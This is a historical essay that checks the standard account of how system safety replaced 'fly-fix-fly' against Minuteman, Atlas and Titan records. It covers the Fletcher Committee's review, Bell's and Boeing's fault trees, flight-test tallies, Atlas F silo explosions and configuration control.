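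The committee's reasoning was close to that of the standard account. It wrote that the risks of missile systems were "too great to wait for experience to show up deficiencies". The engineers on its subcommittee made the same point, writing that the only effective test of safety from unwanted launch would be 600 missiles standing ready across the north-central United States. Like Leveson's point about nuclear weapons, this argument doesn't depend on missile losses, so it supports claim 3 but not claim 2. The committee did cite past accidents in general terms. It noted that the safety devices on ships reflect the history of naval accidents, and that major weapon accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when crews had removed some of the safeguards.

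Its members also distrusted the calculations the program offered as reassurance. The designers had specified a failure probability of 1 in 10²⁵ for one piece of equipment. The committee answered that the chance of having overlooked the worst way to fail was much larger, so such tiny figures had very little meaning. It added that people in similar surroundings don't act independently, noting that hijackings and attacks on police come in spurts. Multiplying one officer's chance of going wrong by another's would therefore understate the chance that both do.

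The committee and its engineers found several specific weaknesses:

- During maintenance, one person could reach the decoders in a silo, learn the launch codes and, given enough time, fire the entire squadron.
- If a launch order was followed by an order to stop, the missiles stayed primed, and a single further launch order from another center would fire them.
- Between the arrival of a squadron's first missile and its fiftieth, several of the safety rules would not yet be in effect.
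- The alert system for the Air Force's bombers, which the committee had not been asked to examine, had a dangerous defect.

The engineers found a possible flaw in the decoder on paper. The decoder in each silo checked an 18-bit firing code, one of 262,144 possible codes, one bit at a time and went back to the start at the first wrong bit. The engineers guessed that random electrical noise might produce a code every tenth of a second, and concluded that it would probably trigger a launch in about 15 hours. That is 540,000 attempts, which give roughly a seven-in-eight chance of hitting the right code. The committee proposed that the decoder refuse another attempt for at least a minute after a wrong code. By the same arithmetic, the average wait for a lucky code would rise from about seven hours to about half a year. The engineers conceded that noise would need a large current to move the mechanism,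 but they thought a power-supply failure might produce one.

The committee's main recommendation was a second lock, which it called the Launch Enable System. A steady tone on a separate network would hold a switch in each silo in the safe position, and the missile could not fire until an officer stopped the tone. Each control center would have a separate switch for each of its ten silos, so the officers could also fire some missiles and hold back others. The committee had first considered putting an officer in a room beside every silo, but the missile division objected that this would double the cost of operating the missile over five years.

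The second lock's designers knowingly accepted a weakness in it. If the cable broke, the tone would stop and the missile could then be launched. A lock that engaged when the tone stopped would have been safer in peacetime, but in war one explosion could have cut the cables from a control center and disabled ten missiles. The committee's general rule was to adopt any measure that increased safety without reducing the force's usefulness, and it said nobody had yet settled the proper balance between safety and usefulness.

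This episode is the strongest support for claim 3. Before Minuteman entered service, experts examined the design, judged its protection against the accidental launch of a single missile unsatisfactory, and proposed a change that the Air Force made. The episode gives less support to claim 4. None of the committee's members was affiliated with a safety office, although the division's own Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group had already reviewed the missile and was worried about access to the silos and about fire. The committee found that the division was working hard to improve on the Pentagon's safety rules but was reluctant to recommend changes because of its tight schedule. It also complained that the safety features it proposed could have been included two or three years earlier, when the system was conceived.

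### Bell Telephone Laboratories and the fault tree

Before the committee reported, the division had asked Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, to look for ways the launch controls could fail. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the system's research arm, completed a Launch Control Safety Study on 15 September 1962, probably as part of that work. Boeing reprinted two sections of the study in its *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* (1963).

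Bell's analysts introduced the fault tree with the example of a domestic water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve sticks AND the burner fails to shut off. The burner fails to shut off if the thermometer OR the controller OR the gas valve fails. When the analysts applied the method to Minuteman, they first separated three kinds of unwanted launch. The first stage might ignite under a closed silo door and explode, the missile might leave the silo without completing its launch sequence, or it might complete the whole sequence. Some faults in the silo's firing circuits tended to cause an explosion in the silo, while a false code in the data equipment would almost always cause a complete launch.

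Bell's sections confirm that the committee's main proposal, the Launch Enable System, had been built. It was part of the first block of changes to the missile, and was meant to protect against accidental launch and to let officers fire missiles one at a time. The analysts showed that many different single faults could arm its switch, because the switch was built to arm itself when something failed. Most of the gates in its part of the fault tree were OR gates. If the light that warned of an armed switch had also failed, the fault could go unnoticed for a long time. The system therefore protected the missile only in combination with the other safeguards.

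They also calculated how much periodic checking helps. Suppose that a launch requires two faults, A and B, to be present at once, and that neither is noticeable without a check. The crew checks for A and repairs it if they find it, but never checks for B. One check halfway through the missile's service cuts the chance of a launch by 25 percent, and nine evenly spaced checks cut it by 45 percent. Even constant checking cuts it only by half, because B can occur first and remain undetected until A occurs. The analysts were surprised that it makes no difference whether the crew checks the more reliable part or the less reliable one.

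Component failures and stray codes forming in the cables turned out to be significant causes of accidental launch. But Bell's analysts warned that their probability figures were "not sacred". They assumed that parts fail at a constant rate, which leaves out early failures and wear, and they valued the numbers mainly as a way to find critical areas.

Bell's report came two months after the first missile was due to be ready, so the fault trees were hardly a precondition for using Minuteman. The Air Force analysed the missile while deploying it, as it did nearly everything else under concurrency.

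### A worked fault tree

A small example shows how the method works and how it can go wrong. The figures, all invented, are yearly chances for a single silo, assuming that nobody notices a fault before the year ends.

| Event | Invented yearly chance |
|---|---|
| The decoder sends a false launch signal | 1 in 1,000 |
| The enable switch sticks in the armed position | 1 in 1,000 |
| The enable tone is lost, which arms the switch | 9 in 1,000 |

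The switch is wrongly armed if it sticks OR the tone is lost. When chances are small, an OR gate adds them, so the result is 0.001 + 0.009, or about 1 in 100. The missile fires if the decoder sends a false signal AND the switch is wrongly armed. If these events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their chances, and 0.001 × 0.01 gives 1 in 100,000, so two rather unreliable safeguards seem reliable together.

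Now suppose the two faults can also have a shared cause. A surge in the silo's power supply, with a chance of 1 in 10,000, both makes the decoder send a false signal and silences the tone. Because the surge defeats both safeguards by itself, its chance must be added to that of the two separate faults, giving 0.0001 + 0.00001, or 110 in a million. A careless analyst who added the surge to each branch and multiplied as before would get 0.0011 × 0.0101, or about 11 in a million, which is ten times too low.

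Engineers at the time knew about this problem. Boeing's mathematicians proved that when branches sharing a fault meet at an AND gate, simple multiplication always gives too low a figure. At an OR gate, simple addition gives a figure that is right or too high. One remedy was to simplify the logic first, so that the shared fault appears only once. A cruder remedy was to treat the shared fault as certain everywhere it appears except one place. In the example, this makes the switch certain to be armed and gives 0.0011, which is ten times too high but errs on the safe side. Both remedies work only if the analyst has noticed that the two branches share a power supply. The Fletcher Committee's objection to tiny probabilities concerned the causes that nobody had noticed.

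### Boeing's follow-on study

Boeing's plan extended the method to a later version of the Minuteman system, WS-133B. Boeing's contract required fault trees for inadvertent launch and for "faulty launch", meaning an authorised launch that lands an armed warhead outside the permitted area. Boeing had to calculate the probability of each, identify the failures that contributed too much, and recommend corrections. Six other companies, including the makers of the rocket motors and the guidance, had to draw detailed trees for their own equipment. Boeing combined them into one tree for the whole system, and the companies met every month to settle how the parts fitted together. Any company could propose a design change, but the Air Force decided whether to make it.

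The analysts combined failure rates by fixed rules. A failure that the crew could detect and repair counted as lasting 48 hours, because it could do harm only if a second failure occurred in that time. One that the system couldn't detect counted as lasting the whole interval between maintenance visits. The analysts calculated the rate for one silo and multiplied it by fifty for a squadron. They called the final figure, the chance of an accidental launch over the system's life, the safety constant.

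The plan shows that by 1963 the Air Force was paying several contractors to look for possible accidents in advance. It is weaker evidence that safety engineers brought about the change. Boeing cites the Bell study, lists of part failure rates, reliability directives, company standards and the missile's design criteria, but not the 1962 safety specification. The method came from telephone engineers and much of the data from reliability engineers, which fits Gordon's admission that other groups were already working on safety when his arrived. Boeing's planners also didn't give a past accident as the reason for the work.

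Boeing's definition of a fault excluded human intervention. The Fletcher Committee had thought the launch officers' behaviour was the least predictable part of the system, and had worried about boredom, collusion and an unstable officer. Boeing's numbers could therefore be sound for the wiring and still leave out much of what had worried the committee.

### Requirements, redactions and flight tests

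The plan describes a method, and the exponents in its sample table of targets are blank, so it can't show whether Boeing found a dangerous failure or whether the Air Force corrected one. The Launch Enable System is better evidence, because Bell's analysts described it as part of the missile a year after the committee proposed it.

The same caution applies to the specifications, since a contractor could meet a requirement only on paper. Lewis and Haug remark that engineers often perform the standard analysis of how each part might fail simply to satisfy an urge to "Do Safety". Hormuth (1977), in *A Guide to DOD System Safety Processes and Organizations*, described the available techniques as ranging from "wild guesses" to precise figures. He had little reason to belittle the discipline, since he was an Air Force major who had worked as a system safety engineer on two aircraft programs and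 wrote the guide to help program managers use it.

When the committee's report was declassified, censors also removed the first of its numbered points about safety, part of the argument for firing missiles selectively, and one of its recommendations for reducing the danger. The committee also refers to a supplement that described possible accidents. If any of the missing passages recorded a real near-launch, the committee's work would be partly a response to experience, which would weaken the case that it came from foresight alone.

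Even the surviving pages do not present analysis as a replacement for testing. The committee wanted the test program to reveal "the unexpected", and its engineers asked for continued testing aimed at safety. All the improvements it considered would have gone through tests at Seattle, at Vandenberg in California and on the Atlantic range. The committee called it a practical certainty that flight and system tests would show the need for changes, and it expected some of those changes to be major. A major change had to pass through the whole test cycle and a change control board, which could take two years. The engineers tried to find the faults that could cause an accidental launch before any missile stood ready to fire, but they still expected to fly the missile to find its other faults and then fix them.

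## Flight-test and accident records

Flight records show how often flights exposed faults that engineers had missed, on Minuteman and on earlier missiles. Accident records show what went wrong on the ground. Both bear on claim 2, that missile losses showed fly-fix-fly had failed, and on claim 3, that the programs then replaced it with analysis before flight.

### Atlas in flight

The Air Force and its contractors flew Atlas in four series, lettered A to D, and added more of the finished missile as they went. According to Cleary's *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, an official history of the launch unit at Cape Canaveral, the planned distance rose from 460 nautical miles for series A to 5,500 for series D. The first missile, launched on 11 June 1957, lost thrust after about 24 seconds and looped through its own fire, and a safety officer sent the command to destroy it. A faulty liquid oxygen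 regulator ended the second flight in September. The third succeeded in December. Johnson counts three successes and five failures in series A.

New versions of Atlas tended to fail at first. The first series B missile exploded in July 1958, but the next three met all their objectives. The first three series D missiles, flown between April and June 1959, all exploded within three minutes of launch. Poor results in the first half of 1959 delayed Atlas's entry into service by sixty days. But Cleary rates seven of the ten series D test flights in the rest of 1959 as very successful or better.

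Johnson gives series D a success rate of 68 percent. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, scored the flights slightly differently. The *SAC Missile Chronology 1939 1988* lists 35 complete successes (71 percent), eight partial successes and six failures in 49 test launches from Cape Canaveral. Cleary's figures for 1959 cover the first 13 flights, of which seven succeeded fully (54 percent). Subtracting them from SAC's total leaves 28 full successes in the remaining 36 flights (78 percent). This comparison is rough because Cleary and SAC may not have scored flights alike. Luck could also explain part of the rise, since there were so few early flights. Still, engineers seem to have removed faults faster than new ones appeared, which counts against claim 2 for the test flights.

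Johnson also sorts thirteen series D failures by cause. Five were random part failures, four were personnel errors, two were engine problems, and two were design flaws that the tests uncovered. Leveson blames most early losses on design, operations and management. If personnel errors belong under operations, her categories cover six of the thirteen, or eight if the engine problems were also matters of design. Her list omits random part failures, the largest group. Both writers could be right, because they may be counting different events. Johnson counts flights of one version of Atlas, while Leveson's remark comes right after her account of Atlas F missiles exploding in their silos.

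"Random part failure" is also a label that depends on how hard the investigators looked. The Space Review's *Launch failures*, an article about accidents that followed small changes, has an example from an Atlas D pad at Cape Canaveral:

- An explosion at lift-off had wrecked the pad. The crew that rebuilt it left out a duct for the exhaust of the engine's turbopump, since that exhaust was tiny beside the main flame.
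- The next Atlas blew up just after ignition. Rocketdyne, the engine maker, concluded that one or two percent of engines would always do that.
- The crew rebuilt the pad again, and another Atlas blew up in the same way.
- Investigators then found that the exhaust, which was rich in unburned fuel, had been hitting the water that flooded the pit under the engines. This produced hydrogen, which filled the engines and exploded at ignition.

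With the duct back in place, the next launch succeeded. The case gives claim 2 some support, because a repair created the fault and the first investigation missed it. Flying and fixing found the cause, but only after two more missiles were lost. The article gives no exact dates or sources for the explosions, so the case illustrates a weakness of the method without showing how common it was.

### Minuteman and Titan

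If claim 3 is right, Minuteman's test record should look different from Atlas's. The table compares the Air Force's figures with a tally that TIME published shortly after the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile, in December 1962.

| Missile | Counted by | Successes | Partial successes | Failures | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas A | Johnson | 3 | not separated | 5 | 38% |
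| Atlas D, Cape Canaveral | *SAC Missile Chronology 1939 1988* | 35 | 8 | 6 | 71% |
| Titan I, Cape Canaveral | *SAC Missile Chronology 1939 1988* | 34 | 9 | 4 | 72% |
| Titan I and II | TIME | 45 | 15 | 4 | 70% |
| Minuteman | TIME | 18 | 4 | 6 | 64% |

Minuteman had a slightly lower share of full successes than Atlas D or Titan, and its record was not improving at the end of the period. Three of the last five Minuteman tests failed at least partly. One missile exploded just after launch, and two fell short of their planned range.

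The rows are not strictly comparable. An Atlas A could count as a success by flying less than a tenth of the distance expected of an Atlas D, while TIME marked down Minuteman missiles that flew well but not far enough. The programs also differed in how complete their first test missiles were. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first flights of Thor, a shorter-range missile from the same office, had only an airframe, an engine, controls and a dummy nose cone, and the guidance system came in a later series. Starting with a simpler vehicle leaves fewer things to go wrong at first. TIME's Titan row also combines Titan I with the newer Titan II, which used different propellants and guidance.

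The sample is also small. Eighteen successes in 28 flights is consistent with a true success rate between about 46 and 79 percent, a range that includes the rates of Atlas D and Titan, so the tally can't show that Minuteman was less reliable than its predecessors. TIME similarly concluded that a few flights are not enough to judge a missile. The tally does show that a program with fault trees and a safety specification was still discovering faults in flight after its first missiles went on alert in Montana in October 1962.

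Those were reliability failures, whereas Bell's and Boeing's analysts were looking for accidental launches. A later flight is closer to their concerns. On 17 October 1963 a crew from Montana launched the first Minuteman in SAC's new series of operational tests. The third stage shut off late, and the nose cone came down 781 nautical miles beyond its target. Boeing's contract for the follow-on system required a fault tree for this kind of event. SAC scored the flight a partial success, and it found the fault by flying a model that had been on alert for a year.

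### How many flights it takes to prove a missile

According to Johnson, engineers at Ramo-Wooldridge calculated that a missile had to succeed in 90 percent of flights under ideal test conditions to have an even chance of working in war. To meet that target, each subsystem could fail only 2 to 3 percent of the time.

The second figure follows from the first. Suppose a missile has four subsystems that fail independently, and all four must work. If each works with probability r, the missile works with probability r⁴. For this to equal 0.9, r must be about 0.974, so each subsystem can fail in about 2.6 percent of flights. With five subsystems, each can fail in about 2.1 percent.

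Proving such figures takes many flights. If a missile's true success rate were exactly 90 percent, the chance of n straight successes would be 0.9^n, which first drops below 5 percent at 29 flights (4.7 percent). So 29 straight successes are needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the missile meets the target. One failure raises the requirement to 46 flights, and two raise it to 61. Engineers would need about 114 straight successes to show that a single subsystem meets its share. Johnson writes that with so few flight tests the subsystem rate could "not be proven statistically".

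The calculations also assume that every flight tested the same missile design. Under fly-fix-fly, each fix changes the design, so strictly the count of flights should restart from zero. The flights that led to those fixes are therefore poor evidence that the missile has become reliable enough.

Flight tests are much better at showing that a missile is unreliable than at showing that it is reliable. A missile that met the 90 percent target would have fallen short of full success about five times in 49 flights, but Atlas D did so 14 times. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it was clear without 114 flights.

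Ramo-Wooldridge concluded from its calculation that it should test components and subsystems thoroughly on the ground and reserve flights for studying how they worked together, because flights were expensive and destroyed the missile. This was the plan from the start of flight testing, so the engineers were not relying on flights alone even before the losses that supposedly taught them not to.

Rare accidents require far more data. To show with the same confidence that a silo had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of launching its missile by accident, the Air Force would have needed about 30,000 missile-years without such a launch. The Minuteman force that McNamara settled on in November 1964 had 1,000 missiles, so this would have taken thirty years with every missile armed throughout. This is the strongest numerical argument for the nuclear half of the standard account.

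Some of the people responsible thought that the Air Force was flying its missiles too little. Johnson quotes Brigadier General Charles Terhune, who had been Schriever's technical director, on the subject in April 1960. Terhune wrote that aircraft revealed their shortcomings over many flights, and that crews made sure these were fixed because their own lives were at risk. Nobody rode in a missile, and he noticed "a tendency to leave it alone so it won't blow up". SAC test-launched one Atlas D from Vandenberg in 1959, seven in 1960 and two in 1961. Also in April 1960, one of Schriever's deputies estimated that missiles were about 56 percent reliable, although the Air Force had told Congress that the figure was near 80. SAC's officers claimed in October that they had never had any chance of hitting a target with an Atlas, but they were also asking for more bombers, which gave them a reason to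 criticize missiles.

Terhune's remark does not fit the standard account well. He was describing a program that had failed to fly, find and fix often enough, and he wanted to remedy this with a better test program.

### Explosions on the ground

Johnson describes two explosions on the ground at Vandenberg in 1960 that destroyed missiles and their test facilities. The first, in March, involved an Atlas. It probably happened on 5 March, the date on a photograph of an Atlas D at Vandenberg in Simpson's *LOX and RP-1* (2006), an article for an association of former missile crews. The second, on 3 December, destroyed a Titan I. Johnson says it happened while crews were loading propellant. Simpson writes that they had finished loading and were lowering the missile back into its silo when the elevator's brake failed and the missile fell to the bottom.

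Johnson adds that the two explosions helped spur the development of the solid-fuelled Minuteman, but they can't have started it. According to SAC's chronology, engineers fired the first Minuteman test missile from a silo, on a nylon tether, in September 1959, six months before the first explosion.

The Atlas F explosions came later and did more damage to the standard missile force. Atlas F stood in its silo with kerosene on board. To launch it, the crew pumped in liquid oxygen at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit and then raised it. Crews practised this in a propellant loading exercise, in which they removed the warhead, loaded about 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen, raised the missile, simulated a launch, lowered the missile and drained the oxygen. SAC ordered the exercises to measure reliability. Four Atlas F silos were lost, all during these exercises. Simpson reconstructs the accidents from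 the Senate hearings of July and August 1964, preserved in the Senate Committee on Armed Services' *Series of Explosions of Air Force's Atlas F Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1964).

At the first site, Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico, the exercise had succeeded and the oxygen was draining when a fire broke out. Investigators suspected either contaminated oxygen or broken bolts in a filter. The Air Force then began sampling the oxygen for contamination, which nobody had previously been required to do.

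In the second accident, also at Walker, one action disabled several safeguards. Fuel had leaked into the silo, and the squadron commander ordered the crew to switch off an electrical circuit listed as nonessential. That circuit powered the main exhaust fan, the pump for the fire-fighting fog and the cooling water for the diesel generators. A diesel overheated and ignited the fuel vapour, the fire burned through control wiring, and a valve opened and poured liquid oxygen into the silo. The investigators blamed both the commander's order and the design of the wiring and the fuel drain. A fault tree that traced each safeguard back to its power supply might well have revealed the weakness before the accident.

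The third Walker silo had failed all seven of its earlier loading exercises. On the eighth, the elevator stuck after about three feet. The crew kept a vent valve closed, and pressure built up in the oxygen tank until the valve opened by itself. The escaping liquid oxygen chilled the elevator's steel cables until they snapped, and the loaded missile dropped the three feet. A misaligned oxygen connection probably caused the accident at Altus in Oklahoma. A contractor who had just finished modifying the site had noticed the misalignment and recorded it as corrected.

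The Atlas F losses are the best evidence for claim 2. Each time, the Air Force corrected what it had found, and the next missile exploded for another reason. The losses also fit Leveson's diagnosis much better than the flight failures do, since investigators pointed to design, crew decisions or supervision in three of the four cases. But concurrency deserves some of the blame. The Air Force had accepted the first silo shortly before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and had not exercised it since. The crew at the second had done three loading exercises before the accident.

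SAC's chronology closely matches Leveson's figures. The Air Force finished deploying Atlas F on 20 December 1962, and the fourth explosion came less than seventeen months later. The six squadrons had twelve missiles each, for a total of 72, one more than the 71 she gives.

### Whether the accidents came first

The table lists the accidents and safety specifications in chronological order. The dates of the silo losses come from SAC's chronology. The date and death toll of the 1965 fire come from the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)*.

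| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1960, probably the 5th | Atlas explodes at Vandenberg |
| July 1960 | The Air Force's missile division opens its safety office |
| 3 December 1960 | Titan I falls in its silo at Vandenberg and explodes |
| April 1962 | First missile safety specification, BSD Exhibit 62-41 |
| 24 May 1962 | Titan I explodes at Chico, California, during a contractor's checks |
| 1963 | MIL-S-38130 extends the requirement beyond missiles |
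| 1 June 1963 | Atlas F silo lost at Walker, site 1 |
| 13 February 1964 | Atlas F silo lost at Walker, site 5 |
| 9 March 1964 | Atlas F silo lost at Walker, site 2 |
| 14 May 1964 | Atlas F silo lost at Altus, site 6 |
| 9 August 1965 | Fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, kills 53 workers |
| 1966 | MIL-S-38130A, a revised version for the whole Defense Department |
| July 1969 | MIL-STD-882 |

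The list is incomplete. The web page *Site Accidents At Operational Bases* mentions three more Atlas accidents at Vandenberg, during test launches of one Atlas E and two Atlas F missiles.

The first Atlas F silo exploded more than a year after the first specification, so the Atlas F losses cannot have prompted it. Nor can they have prompted the Fletcher Committee's 1961 report or Bell's 1962 fault trees. Leveson puts the explosions before system safety, which is the wrong order for the explosions she describes in most detail. If silo accidents partly motivated Minuteman's safety program, as Lewis and Haug suggest, they must have been the Titan I explosions, and the December 1960 explosion is the better candidate.

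The 1960 explosions came early enough to have prompted the safety specification, but Johnson does not connect either one with it. In November 1960, between the two explosions, an Air Force board that studied missile reliability blamed inadequate testing and training and poor control of quality and design changes, and asked for more testing.

Defenders of the standard account could argue that the Atlas F losses mattered later, by persuading the rest of the military to adopt what the missile division had begun. The dates allow this for the Defense Department's versions of 1966 and 1969, which came after the losses and the Senate hearings that publicised them. At least one Atlas F silo had also been lost by the time Gordon wrote of costly mishaps in 1964. But the wider specification of 1963 preceded three of the four losses, and the arguments for it were in print before any of them.

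Porch (1962), in *Missile Safety*, written at the RAND Corporation with help from the Air Force's safety office, presented most of the argument that textbooks later made. A pilot can often land a damaged aircraft, she wrote, and mechanics can repair it and return it to service, whereas a small fault can destroy a whole missile. She concluded that the Air Force had to identify malfunctions and prevent them "before they occur even once". She also noted that most missile accidents began in the ground equipment. The Atlas F accidents began there too, and the first Atlas F explosion came six months after her article appeared in December 1962. Porch gets the temperature of liquid oxygen wrong by more than 100 degrees, so her article is better evidence of what the safety office believed than of the engineering.

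Congress was at first worried about the missiles' reliability. In January 1964 Senator John Stennis ordered his staff to review them because Barry Goldwater and McNamara had quarrelled in public over whether they would work if needed (Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee 1964). The Air Force had already approved a plan on 24 May 1963, eight days before the first silo at Walker exploded, to retire Atlas D, Atlas E and Titan I. McNamara added Atlas F in November 1964, and Simpson reports that some people at the time thought the accidents had hastened the decision.

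## Histories written from program archives

Flight records show that Atlas improved, but not why. Historians who worked through the Air Force's papers offer an explanation, and safety engineers play no part in the most detailed version. Johnson attributes the improvement to thorough ground testing, inspection and tracking of parts, and configuration control. He gives the credit to Schriever's officers, Boeing, Ramo-Wooldridge, and Ramo-Wooldridge's successor, Space Technology Laboratories.

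### What the missile office left out

Army practice between the world wars was more careful than the textbooks' account of early aircraft development as flying until something broke. *The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson's history of management in American and European space programs, describes a routine nicknamed "fly before you buy". The contractor built a prototype, the X-model, and the Army tested it and recommended changes. The contractor made the changes and built a second prototype, the Y-model, which the Army also tested. Production drawings came only after the Army had approved the Y-model. The Army's project officers concentrated on safety and on finding weaknesses in the design.

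By the 1950s, engineers at Wright Field in Ohio were reviewing an aircraft's specifications, designs and hardware at every stage. Test pilots, crews and mechanics reported anything unsatisfactory, and the engineers analysed their reports. Claim 1 is right that aircraft designers learned by flying and fixing, but they did so within a system of inspections.

That system didn't fit missiles, which had no pilots to report problems and flew only once. Contractors ran the tests while officers watched. Schriever's office also dropped many of the usual reviews to save time. Ramo-Wooldridge could formally order design changes, but its engineers often preferred to persuade contractors in meetings, so many changes never appeared in a contract. In June 1956 a committee looking into the resulting cost overruns concluded that almost everyone had been "more interested in getting his work done fast than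 in observing regulations".

Johnson thinks that when Schriever's office cut red tape, it also removed checks that a large program needs. He blames the test failures on the missing checks and on the novelty of the technology. If he is right, the early losses are poor evidence for claim 2, because they discredited a hurried departure from aircraft practice more than the practice itself. Schriever later conceded that Ramo-Wooldridge had done for his office what Wright Field's engineers did for aircraft. But novelty may explain more of the losses than Johnson allows. Johnson notes that all the early rocket experimenters, including Robert Goddard in the United States and Wernher von Braun in Germany, had spectacular explosions, and none of them worked under Schriever's rules.

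### Testing on the ground

Ramo-Wooldridge planned to test mostly on the ground, including captive tests, in which engineers fired the engines while holding the rocket down on its pad. The first missiles to fly would have only an airframe, engines and an autopilot. Once those worked, the engineers would add subsystems from flight to flight until a complete missile with its warhead succeeded.

Engineers had good reason to start with ground tests, because a test bench could reveal many of the faults that caused missiles to fail. According to figures from testing organisations, which Johnson cites alongside a 1955 Air Force symposium on reliability, electronic parts such as vacuum tubes, wires and relays caused two-thirds of missile failures. Mechanical faults, mostly hydraulic leaks, caused about a fifth. In late 1955, well before the first Atlas flight, the Air Force had the Atlas contractor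 start collecting statistics on component failures. Ramo-Wooldridge used such data to decide how much unreliability to allow in each part of the missile.

The harshest tests came later, with Atlas D, when engineers at Space Technology Laboratories stressed components "until failure was attained". They built vacuum chambers and vibration tables to expose parts to flight conditions before any of them flew. By 1959 the tests also covered operating procedures and crew training. The engineers classified each failure and entered it in a central database.

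A rocket's engines shake the whole vehicle at many frequencies, so a loose joint or a broken wire could be a problem for several departments at once. In *The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson traces the new discipline of reliability engineering and a stronger role for quality assurance to this problem. Quality assurance inspectors watched and documented manufacturing, and the military gave them their own reporting channels so that contractors and officials could not easily press them to keep quiet. Stieglitz had wanted a similar standing for safety groups in 1946.

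Colonel Edward Hall, the rocket engineer in Schriever's office, thought that experiment mattered much more than scientific analysis. He had joined on condition that Ramo-Wooldridge would have no technical authority over him or his contractors. He said later that its "great scientists" could not do the job because a ballistic missile was not "a scientific job". Hall plainly disliked the firm, but Johnson agrees with him about engines. Small changes in the flow of burning propellant can have large and irregular effects, so engineers worked out the shape of a combustion chamber by trial, with little help from calculation. Von Braun's team exploded small bombs in the exhaust of the Saturn engines to check that the combustion would recover. Some problems appeared only in flight, such as the "pogo" vibration that fuel sloshing in the tanks and lines can set off.

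Hall's view that experiment should come first matters to the standard account because he also started Minuteman, which textbooks present as the first triumph of analysis before flight. In late 1957 he barged into the office of Charles Terhune, Schriever's technical director, and argued that large solid-fuel rockets had become practical. Schriever took him to Washington, and Air Force headquarters approved the program.

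Analysis played a part from early on. Ramo-Wooldridge found that Martin had planned a poor trajectory for Titan, and a better one added 600 miles to the missile's range. But that calculation concerned performance. To find weak parts, engineers tested them until they broke, then strengthened them and tested again, which is trial and correction without flying the missile. Claim 1 is too simple for Atlas, because its engineers planned extensive ground tests before the first launch. Claim 3 is right that practice changed after the early failures, but much of the change was more testing.

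### Configuration control

Ground tests are little help if the missile on the pad differs from the one in the drawings. Engineers traced several failed tests to such mismatches. In the rush to repair faults, contractors, launch crews or the Air Force had modified missiles without recording the changes. Space Technology Laboratories and the Air Force responded with configuration control.

Aircraft engineers already had a simpler version, the design freeze. They stopped changing the design at a certain point so that the factory could build it, and anyone who wanted a later change had to submit a formal request. Boeing had developed this further on its commercial and military aircraft, and brought its methods to Minuteman when it became the contractor for assembly and testing. It numbered every item it had to deliver, recorded the technical requirements, kept a single set of linked records,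 and had a board review each change. Boeing did not emphasise the system in its 1958 proposal, but the Air Force soon decided it was important.

In its developed form, configuration control worked roughly like this:

1. Engineers froze a design and recorded which drawings, specifications and procedures applied to each piece of hardware.
2. Anyone who wanted a change submitted a request, with an estimate of its cost and the delay it would cause.
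3. A board with members from every affected organisation worked out what else would have to change.
4. If the board approved, the government committed itself to paying, and the contractor altered the hardware and the documents together. If the board refused, the contractor was liable for any costs.

Johnson gives the example of an engineer who needs to raise a power supply from 5 volts to 7. Every component that draws on the supply then has to change too. Without a board, the engineer responsible for one of those components might learn of the change only when the part burned out in a test.

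The estimates in the second step turned an engineering procedure into a way to control money. A manager could reject any request without them, and could later hold engineers to the figures they gave. Johnson thinks the idea came from managers at Boeing, or possibly from Colonel Samuel Phillips, who took over Minuteman because Hall was too abrasive to run it for long. The evidence doesn't settle which. Phillips quickly saw the idea's importance and promoted it.

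By the early 1960s Space Technology Laboratories had added a way of tracing designs back to their purpose. Engineers might start with one requirement, such as delivering a one-megaton warhead 5,000 miles away to within a mile. They would divide it into narrower and narrower requirements until each component had its own. This method comes closer to the analysis in the standard account than anything else Johnson describes, but it was meant to make the missile do its job.

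The Air Force board that reported on missile reliability in November 1960 asked for extra testing and other improvements, which it named Golden Ram. After the Titan explosion that December, the Secretary of Defense ordered his own investigation. Another Pentagon study criticised rushed test schedules in May 1961, and a Senate subcommittee that held hearings that spring called the schedules too optimistic.

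The table puts these measures in order with the main dates in the history of system safety.

| Date | Measure or event |
|---|---|
| Late 1955 | Atlas contractor begins collecting failure statistics |
| February 1957 | New procedures tie Ramo-Wooldridge's directives to cost estimates |
| June 1957 | First Atlas flight |
| Autumn 1959 | Configuration control begins on Minuteman |
| July 1960 | Missile division opens its safety office |
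| September 1960 | First Atlas under a configuration control board flies |
| November 1960 | Air Force board proposes Golden Ram |
| April 1962 | First missile safety specification |
| 1962 | Missile division issues its first general rules for configuration control |

Most of the work on reliability was under way before the safety office opened, which counts against claim 4 as an explanation for the gains in reliability. The dates also limit how much of those gains could have come from configuration control. Atlas D's flight results were already much better in the second half of 1959, about a year before the first Atlas under a control board flew. Ground testing and repairs after failed flights are more likely causes of that improvement.

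Configuration control also made flight tests more useful. If engineers don't know exactly which parts a missile carried, they cannot tell what its failure means, and a repair to the drawings may never reach the next missile. The rebuilt Atlas D pad, where the crew left out an exhaust duct, shows the harm an unreviewed change could do. A review board could have asked why the duct was there. But configuration control depended on honest records. At Altus, site of the last Atlas F silo explosion, a contractor had recorded a misaligned oxygen connection as corrected when it was not.

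### Flying the complete missile at once

Minuteman's switch to all-up testing is also easy to mistake for the end of fly-fix-fly. Ramo-Wooldridge's original plan added subsystems one flight at a time, but Minuteman's managers chose to test them all together from the start. The first Minuteman, launched from Cape Canaveral on 1 February 1961, flew with all three stages live.

The argument for all-up testing is that engineers learn little from flying a partial vehicle. Suppose a three-stage rocket needs three good flights at each step. If engineers fly the first stage alone under dummy upper stages, then add the second and then the third, they need nine flights, and only the last three show how the whole rocket behaves. They could learn this from all nine flights if they flew the complete rocket each time. The drawback is that a first-stage failure also destroys the upper stages before they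 can be tested, and a fault is harder to trace when everything is new. The method therefore suits a program that has tested each stage thoroughly on the ground. Minuteman's engineers could fire its solid motors on test stands, and they had begun tethered launches from a silo in 1959.

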